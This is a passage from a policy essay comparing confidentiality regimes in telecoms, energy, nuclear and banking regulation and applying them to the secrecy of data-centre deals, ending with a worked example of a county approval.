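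By August 2025, almost three years after the system opened, only 22 agencies had direct access. The FCC's *Resilient Networks; Disruptions to Communications* (2025) acknowledges that several emergency agencies had declined to join because they found the requirements too burdensome. The FCC had estimated that applying would take about five hours and renewing about the same each year. That is little work for a state government, so responsibility for other organisations' leaks may have deterred some agencies more than the paperwork did.

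The FCC asked in 2025 whether it should drop the annual training, simplify the certification and keep fewer facts confidential. Its May 2026 order, *Resilient Networks*, made reporting easier for companies but has no section on easing agencies' access. The Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025) describes congressional bills to improve outage reporting. It also cites research in which some first responders worried that they lacked the training to handle new data, a problem that simpler applications would not solve.

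The FCC also required companies to file a final report within 24 hours of the end of disaster reporting, stating what remained broken and when they expected service to return. These estimates were often wrong, because repairs depended on clearing blocked roads and getting spare parts. The FCC abolished the final report in 2026, after concluding that emergency managers who relied on bad estimates could send help to the wrong places. An agency that asks a data-centre developer for a completion date should separate what the developer has measured from what it predicts.

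### Energy: grid secrets and protective orders

Electricity regulators handle two kinds of secret under different rules. An attacker could use the design of a substation to cause a blackout, while a competitor could use the price in a power contract to win business.

FERC calls the security material Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). Its *Electronic CEII Request Form* describes this as specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or proposed infrastructure. The category excludes classified information and the general location of a power line. FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act* notes that much of this material was public until the attacks of 11 September 2001.

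In 2015, Congress required FERC to write rules for protecting and sharing information about critical electric infrastructure, and FERC did so in *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016). An outsider who needs a protected document can apply to FERC and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Protection lasts up to five years unless officials renew it. Officials who deliberately leak protected information can face sanctions, and outsiders who break the agreement can lose access.

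Companies have an incentive to label embarrassing documents as security risks. FERC's *CEII Filing Guide* therefore requires them to justify the label and separate the protected parts from the rest, which stays public. For example, a utility could withhold a substation's wiring diagram, but it couldn't withhold the substation's cost just because both appeared in the same document.

The rules are less useful if officials do not recognise a sensitive document. In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal FERC analysis which found that attacks on nine key substations could black out most of the country. The Department of Energy's inspector general later concluded that FERC staff should have classified at least one related presentation when they created it. Agencies can be a source of leaks, so their promises of confidentiality depend on their own controls.

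Protective orders deal mainly with commercial secrets. When a utility asks a regulator to approve new electricity rates, consumer groups and large customers can oppose the request. They may need to read the utility's contracts, which could also be valuable to its competitors. The regulator or a judge can issue a protective order that lets the opponents' lawyers and outside experts read the contracts after signing a confidentiality agreement. Employees who buy or sell power for a competitor usually cannot get access this way.

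The readers may use the documents only for that case. They file one version of their evidence under seal and another with the secrets removed. They question witnesses about the secrets in a closed session. After the case, they normally have to return or destroy their copies. Anyone who breaks the order can face sanctions from the regulator and a claim for damages.

For example, an expert representing household customers might read a data centre's contract and find that its minimum payments would cover only 60% of the cost of a new power line. The expert could tell the regulator, which could demand higher payments or reject the contract. In its public decision, the regulator might say the payments were too low to protect other customers, without revealing the amount.

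Protective orders have an advantage over inspections by officials alone, because they give the evidence to someone with a strong reason to find mistakes in it. But a small consumer group may not be able to afford an expert, and households have to trust the expert's judgement because the expert cannot tell them what the contract contains. The order also ends with the case, so another regulator considering the same developer's next project may have to start again.

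### Nuclear plants and classified information

Nuclear companies must give the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) detailed physical protection and security plans for their plants. The NRC's *2021 Part 73 Final Supporting Statement* (2021) calls the contents of these plans essential to the agency's work. Inspectors use the plans to check whether guards, barriers and alarms could stop an attack, and the NRC can require changes or impose penalties.

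Much of this material is Safeguards Information, which is legally unclassified. NRC (2005) explains that people must still handle it more like classified material than like ordinary business secrets. The duty applies to anyone who produces, receives or acquires it, including people who do not work for a nuclear company, and anyone who deliberately discloses it can face criminal charges. These rules are much stricter than the rule for a bank's own documents.

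To read it, a person normally needs an FBI criminal-records check, a background check that finds them trustworthy, and a "need to know", under the Code of Federal Regulations. Congress extended the fingerprinting requirement to more people in 2005, according to NRC (2008). Some officials are exempt from the checks because of their positions. An older version of the NRC rules listed members of authorised congressional committees, state governors and certain representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency among those who could have access.

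Classified information has a separate system. The government classifies material as confidential, secret or top secret if its disclosure could damage national security. A clearance means the government has investigated a person and trusts them with material up to a particular level. Employees of nuclear companies can obtain clearances. NRC's *Classified information, access and protection; conformance to national policies* explains that the agency's rules largely follow presidential orders on secrecy. Members of Congress get access because they hold office, but their staff need clearances.

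People may read a classified document only if they have a clearance and need the document for their work. An engineer with a top-secret clearance at one nuclear plant would have no right to read another plant's security plan. This rule limits the damage that one dishonest or careless person can do.

Much depends on who decides whether someone has a need to know. In an NRC licensing hearing, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the originator of the information make the initial decision, even though the originator may be the company the requester wants to challenge. If NRC staff also hold the document, they decide instead. The official presiding over the hearing settles disputes. Without that right of appeal, a company could deny its critics the evidence they needed. The FCC avoided some of these disputes by basing access on an agency's legal duties, but that test also excluded agencies that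 could have made good use of the reports.

### When an official cannot give reasons

An official with a security clearance can have good reasons for a decision and be unable to state them. For example, a governor who has read a nuclear plant's security plan might oppose a proposed data centre next door because it would block the guards' view of one approach. Revealing that reason would tell an attacker where the plant was vulnerable, and even a vague reference to security might suggest where to look.

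The developer then can't answer the objection or offer to move the building. Residents can't tell whether the governor is protecting them or using security as an excuse to favour another developer. A legislator with access to the plan could check the governor's claim but couldn't explain to voters why it was right.

Officials can reduce this problem by looking for public evidence that supports the same decision. A judge may also be able to read the secret evidence in private and rule on whether it justifies the decision. A third approach is to let independent auditors read everything and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details.

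In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided what kind of attack nuclear plants had to be able to resist. The precise requirements were secret, but the auditors reported publicly that NRC staff had removed some weapons from their proposals after the industry objected. This made it appear that the staff had based the changes on what companies found feasible to defend against rather than on the threat itself. The public could learn of a problem with the decision without learning which weapons a plant could not stop.

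### Choices for AI infrastructure

The arrangements differ most in whether firms have to report, whether reports can lead to punishment, and how long the secrecy lasts.

| Arrangement | Must firms report? | Can a report count against them? | When does secrecy end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examinations | Yes | Yes | No fixed date |
| Aviation safety programmes | Mostly voluntary | Usually not for honest mistakes | No fixed date, but some programmes publish reports without names |
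| Telecoms outages | Yes | FCC can investigate; other agencies may use reports only for emergency work | No fixed date |
| Protected grid information | Yes, if a filing requires it | Yes | After five years, unless renewed |
| Protective orders | Yes, if relevant to the case | Yes | Usually no fixed date, but readers give up their copies after the case |
| Nuclear security plans | Yes | Yes | When the material no longer meets the legal test |

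Compulsory reporting suits most of the evidence about AI infrastructure. A cloud provider with idle chips has little reason to volunteer its logs, nor does a developer with four requests for the same project. The FCC's disaster reporting system shows the weakness of voluntary reporting. It was voluntary from its launch in 2007 until February 2025, and it remains voluntary for satellite companies, which have never filed a report. Telecoms rules are also a good model for reporting sudden losses of data-centre demand, such as the 1,500 megawatts that disconnected in Virginia. A site could be required to notify its grid operator within two hours of any drop above a fixed size and explain the cause within 30 days.

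Protected reports like those used in aviation would suit smaller warning signs at these sites. An engineer who noticed that backup equipment had nearly disconnected a data centre for no good reason might report it if the company could not lose its connection as a result. But if no rule covers the equipment, qF is zero, and the company gains nothing by reporting. NERC's planned standards for data centres could give companies a reason to report if they carried penalties and reduced them for companies that reported their own mistakes.

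The same protection would make little sense for evidence about subsidies, loans or mergers, because the authority must be able to decide against the company. The FCC's ban on using outage reports in merger reviews may encourage frank reporting, but it also means a competition authority has to collect its own evidence. An AI agency could copy the ban for reports of technical failures while leaving ordinary contracts and usage logs available to other authorities. As in banking, it could also specify that a company's own records do not become secret just because the agency has a copy.

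The bank examiner's continuous access would be much harder to copy. A bank needs a licence, so supervisors can enforce demands that they might otherwise spend years pursuing in court. No American authority licenses a company simply to run a large computing cluster. Bank supervisors could, however, use their existing powers to test how banks would cope if chip rents halved, and publish each bank's estimated losses. They would need to be careful where one borrower accounted for most of a bank's data-centre loans, because the bank's result could reveal that borrower's financial position.

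Protective orders need little adaptation, since regulators already use them in electricity cases. They would be most useful where a data centre's contract determines how much other customers pay. They would not help with a tax break that applies automatically, because there is no case for an opponent to join.

Nuclear-style background checks would be excessive for most of these records. A utilisation rate or a lease is a commercial secret, but a leak would rarely endanger anyone. Even the FCC's lighter conditions put off agencies that could have used its data. Strict controls make more sense for information that could help an attacker, such as the detailed layout of a site's power supply or the weaknesses in its security.

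These records also stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A weakness in a building may last as long as the building does. The price of a chip-hour goes out of date much faster, and a rival that learned of a secret discount five years later could not respond in time to discourage it. An agency could let secrecy for prices and utilisation expire after five years unless the company showed why it should continue. Officials must make a similar decision about whether to renew protection for grid information. If the agency had kept the records, historians, auditors and voters could then check whether it had acted sensibly on what it knew.

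## The argument for restricted access over publication

Officials who decide when a secret should expire have already accepted that they may keep it. The argument for letting them do so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the evidence needed for oversight would cause harm if an authority published it.
2. A competent authority can receive that evidence without causing the harm.
3. The authority will use it.
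4. The authority will use it in the public interest.
5. So restricted access is better than publication for that evidence.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because publication might do enough extra good to outweigh the harm. Let V be the value of getting a decision right, r the chance that officials get it right if only they have the record, and p the chance if everyone has it. Let H be the harm from publication and ℓ the chance of a leak that does the same harm. Restricted access is better if

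rV − ℓH > pV − H

which is the same as (1 − ℓ)H > (p − r)V.

For example, if V is $100 million, r is 50%, p is 70% and ℓ is 10%, restricted access is better only if publication would do more than about $22 million of harm. If companies would tell officials much less under a publication rule, p could be lower than r, and restricted access would be better even if publication did no harm. But r may be lower than officials think. If they have an 80% chance of receiving the record, an 80% chance of then using it and, if they do, an 80% chance of using it well, the chance of all three is only about half.

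### What a rival could do with a figure

Some records clearly satisfy the first premise, such as a plan of a site's security or the prices that helped Danish concrete makers stop discounting. But companies also claim secrecy for much less sensitive facts. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) describes an agreement with a local water authority in Georgia in which even the company's name was blacked out. Amazon redacted a fee as "business sensitive" in documents it gave Senator Chuck Grassley, who replied that there was no basis for hiding it from Congress.

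The secrecy can also fail. The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat* reports that residents of Calvert County, Maryland, learned of a possible data centre when Amazon advertised for a construction manager. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, defends early confidentiality but says that construction workers make a project the "worst kept secret ever".

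An authority can test a trade secrecy claim by asking what a rival could do with the figure, and for how long. Cofone and Strandburg argue that trade secrecy benefits society only if competitors could otherwise copy an innovation before its maker recovered the investment. A new cooling design might meet that standard, but a site's water use almost certainly would not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that developers lose little when they publish what their competitors already know.

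A company's loss is not always a loss to society. Suppose a developer has privately settled on one county because no other has enough spare power. The county thinks it has competitors and offers a $20 million tax break. Publishing the developer's list of sites would cost the developer $20 million and save the county the same amount. The developer's loss therefore shouldn't count as harm in the argument for restricted access.

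Some reasons for secrecy justify only a delay. In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), Wes Cummins, who runs the data-centre developer Applied Digital, says the company uses non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) mainly because of securities law. Plans for a new campus could move the company's share price, and officials who didn't know the rules might illegally trade on that information. Announcing the plans to everyone at once would also prevent this.

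Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, says that without NDAs her agency's work "just doesn't happen". But West Feliciana Parish, in the same state, is getting a $10 billion data centre without one, and it posted the signed deal, the land appraisals and the water and power agreements online. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all said in 2026 that they would end or phase out NDAs with local governments. Microsoft's *Putting communities first* says the company will still try to protect trade secrets and the detailed designs and security controls it submits for building permits. That list is much shorter than what a typical NDA covers, and it is probably a better guide to what needs protecting.

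### Leaks, and records that never arrive

Officials can't always keep a secret. Pima County, Arizona, agreed to keep Amazon's role in Project Blue, a planned data centre, secret for five years. Arizona Luminaria (2025) used an internal county memo to reveal Amazon's role while the project was still seeking approvals.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking a record, independently of the others, five readers give about a 5% chance of a leak and fifty give about 39%. An authority can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access, or by reading the documents on the company's computers and keeping no copy. It should also request only the records it needs, so that it holds fewer that could leak.

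Project Blue also shows that restricted access can leave out the people who make the decision. The NDA concealed key details from some of the county's elected supervisors, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Secrecy around Project Blue prompts calls for NDA limits*. The supervisors voted 3–2 in June 2025 to sell 290 acres for the project. Some county staff therefore knew more about the project than the people with the authority to decide on the sale.

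Rejecting a project for lack of evidence can be costly too. The Texas Tribune reports that Hood County, Texas, rejected a developer's plan because it didn't specify the site's water source, and the developer sued. A small county may approve a project it doesn't understand rather than pay for a court case.

### Whether officials will act

Even officials with good access to evidence may not check it. In Fayette County, Georgia, the public water utility ran the pipes and sent the bills, but it started investigating only after residents of a subdivision noticed low water pressure. It then found two industrial-scale connections feeding a data-centre campus, according to Fortune (2026). Skibell (2026) reports in *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* that the campus had taken nearly 30 million gallons without initially paying. The county at first accused the operator, QTS,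 of using unauthorised lines, but the utility's own poor record-keeping was at least partly to blame for the missed bills.

Staffing is part of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* concludes that data-centre development has outpaced most local governments' capacity to respond. A state could pay for shared experts and bar counties from approving a project until someone had certified in writing that they had examined the evidence. These measures would help counties that lack staff more than counties that are unwilling to act.

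Publication doesn't make regulators willing to act either. In April 2025, campaigners photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, more than twice as many as the company had disclosed. The mayor said xAI had told him that only 15 were operating. Thermal images taken days later showed 33 giving off significant heat, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*. The law centre opposes the facility, but its images are direct evidence that the turbines were running. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the campaigners hoped the county health department would intervene, but it never did. County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, although long-standing federal policy said they did, and in July the county permitted 15.

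However, public evidence can reach someone else who can act. After thermal drone footage showed unpermitted turbines at another xAI site, in Southaven, Mississippi, the civil rights group NAACP sued the company over 27 of them. The law centre and Earthjustice, a group of environmental lawyers, are representing the NAACP. If a reluctant regulator had been the only one to know about the turbines, there might have been no lawsuit.

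### Whose interests officials serve

An authority is captured when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, which can happen without bribery. Fayette County charged QTS $147,474 for the missing water but did not fine it, explaining that the company was "our largest customer, and we have to be partners", according to Tom's Hardware. In Claremore, Oklahoma, the city manager signed an NDA with a developer and then advised one of its executives to talk privately with members of the local tax incentive district before holding a public meeting, The Frontier reports.

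Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, the board that negotiated an Applied Digital data centre approved it in April 2026 with little public discussion. At a town hall in June, officials and company representatives said an outside study had found that the data centre's environmental impact would be negligible, but that they would not release it. They may have been right, but a captured board with a poor study could have said the same, so residents had little reason to change their minds.

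Bourgeois argues that NDAs make officials "more forthcoming", because companies tell them more and they can bring more people into the talks. That may be true, but including more people offers little protection if they all want the project to succeed. At least one person with access should have a reason to look for problems, as opposing counsel does under a protective order.

### The case for public access

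Neighbours notice things that officials don't think to ask about. The residents in Fayette County knew, without seeing a contract, that their water pressure had dropped. Hiring more inspectors can't fully replace neighbours, because nobody knows in advance which resident will notice what. Published figures make residents' observations more useful, because they can compare what the company promised with the water they get.

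Journalists and researchers can also compare places. Some developers sign community benefit agreements, which promise a locality money or other help for hosting a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* reports that researchers had to hunt for examples because developers and officials often negotiate these agreements under NDAs. A county that can't see what others obtained can't easily judge the offer it receives.

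We can't tell from these cases whether outsiders or officials catch more errors, because an error that outsiders catch becomes news, while one that an official quietly corrects usually does not. But the cases do show that outsiders catch some errors that officials miss, so p can be well above r.

Public access can also change a decision. After residents learned more about Project Blue, the Tucson city council unanimously refused to annex the site, a step the developer had wanted in order to get water for cooling. Whether or not that was the right choice, the council made it with more information than the county supervisors had when they sold the land. The developer then sought approval for a power supply without the annexation, so the public's influence had limits.

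Another argument for public access doesn't depend on better results, so no value of V in the formula accounts for it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, draws on political theory to argue that a legitimate authority must justify its decisions with reasons that the people bound by them can assess, and that those people need a practical way to challenge the decisions. On this view, a county that secretly makes the right choice still wrongs its residents, because they have to live with the noise, the bills and the power line but are told only that somebody trustworthy has considered the matter.

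Taken strictly, this would forbid officials from relying on any secret, including the security plan of a nuclear plant. A more plausible version is that officials always owe people reasons, and also owe them the evidence unless publishing it would do a specific harm. The reasons also have to come in time. Shannon McManus, who livestreamed the Rapides town hall, said that the information should have been available "before decisions were made, not after".

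### Mixed designs

The strongest objections to restricted access are about whether officials are diligent and loyal, so a good design lets outsiders check both while keeping confidential the few records that need protection.

Pima County now publishes after a delay. Its 2025 policy limits NDAs to 180 days, with possible extensions, and requires confidential reports to the elected supervisors while an NDA is in force. The county must disclose a project's details at least 90 days before any county body votes on it. Supervisor Steve Christy objected that this would signal to companies that the county was "not open for business". Arizona Luminaria reports that the board extended the policy to other kinds of land development in 2026, again over his opposition.

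Tying disclosure to the vote is much better than a fixed period, which could end after the decision. But the rule sets no deadline for disclosure if a project needs no county vote. Christy's worry would also be less serious if every county had the same rule. MLex reports that state attempts to restrict data-centre NDAs have largely failed, with one exception, against opposition from business groups. The companies' own pledges don't always cover their partners. Saxena notes that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still subject to two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

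Publishing totals and giving vetted researchers access to data are better for finding patterns across many sites than for making a decision about one site. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires researchers to show that the access they request to a platform's data is necessary and proportionate, and it lets the platform propose other data instead. Settling such a request could easily take longer than a county has before a vote.

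An independent body that examines the secret evidence and publishes only its verdict can sometimes work faster. Several American states are developing this idea for AI models and call such bodies independent verification organisations. California passed a law in September 2026 for officially designating them, but does not require AI companies to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. These laws don't cover claims about a data centre's water or finances, though similar procedures could.

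*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes how such a body should work. Before testing, the verifier would write down its question, its methods and the evidence it needed. A company that objected to a request could offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would decide. If the company still withheld something important, the verifier could report that it had insufficient evidence, so the company could not pass by refusing to cooperate. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the verifier had examined, what it concluded and what it could not establish.

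Residents of Rapides Parish would have learned far more from a statement like that than from the word "negligible". They would still have had to trust it, and verifiers can be captured too. Kalkar and colleagues want someone other than the company under review to pay the reviewer. They also warn that the few qualified AI evaluators often share professional and social circles with the companies' staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a similar combination of public summaries, redacted reports and secure audits for AI models that companies use internally.

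Finally, a law can make officials publish what they decided and why. This costs little and can be combined with any of the other designs. Officials may write reasons that sound better than their real ones, but a written reason gives a journalist or a court something specific to test.

### One approval, item by item

Suppose a county runs its own electricity and water utilities and must decide whether to approve a 300-megawatt data centre. The county would earn money from the site, so residents have reason to worry that it won't be impartial. The table applies the test of what a reader could do with each item, and for how long.

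| Item | Possible harm from publication | How long the harm lasts | What the county should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other sites the developer is considering | Landowners raise their prices | Until the developer buys land | Keep secret until then |
| Tenant's name | Rivals learn where it is expanding | Months | Publish 90 days before the vote |
| Tax break | Developer loses bargaining power elsewhere | Not a harm to the public | Publish 90 days before the vote |
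| Peak power demand, water use, backup generators | Rivals estimate the site's size | Until they can see the buildings | Publish 90 days before the vote, then publish actual use every year |
| Length of the tenant's lease | Rivals time an offer to the tenant | Until the lease ends | Have an independent body check it and publish a verdict |
| Price the tenant pays for computing | Rivals match or stop offering discounts | A few years | Don't collect it |
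| Layout of power supply and security | Attackers find weak points | As long as the layout is in use | Show it only to named inspectors |
| Minute-by-minute power use after opening | Rivals infer what work the site does | Perhaps a year or two | Publish totals and admit vetted researchers |

The county needs to know the terms of the lease because the utility's other customers will have to pay for the rest of a new power line if the tenant leaves before it is paid off. Suppose the line costs $120 million, which the utility will recover evenly over 20 years, and the tenant has committed to eight. Ignoring interest, payments during the lease would cover $48 million and leave $72 million at risk. The county doesn't need the price of computing, since no likely figure would change its decision.

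The independent body could confirm that the lease covers less than half of the 20 years, and the county could approve the project on condition that the developer deposits $72 million. But if the county published that sum, anyone could divide it by the line's annual cost of $6 million, find that 12 of the 20 years were uncovered and conclude that the lease runs for eight. If the county rounded the deposit up to the next multiple of $20 million, which is $80 million, a rival could conclude only that the lease runs for between about seven and ten years. The county could also demand a deposit for the full $120 million from every developer. It would then not need to see the lease, but a developer with a reliable long-term tenant would have to tie up far more money than necessary.

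In its published reasons, the county could state the expected water use, the cost of the line, the size of the tax break and why it required a deposit. It should also state which documents it had kept secret, who had read them and when the secrecy would end. A resident who thought the water estimate was too low could challenge it before the vote, and check it against the meter a year after the site opened. Residents would have to trust the verdict on the lease for longer, until the lease ended and the county could publish the independent body's full report. They could then see whether the verdict had been honest.
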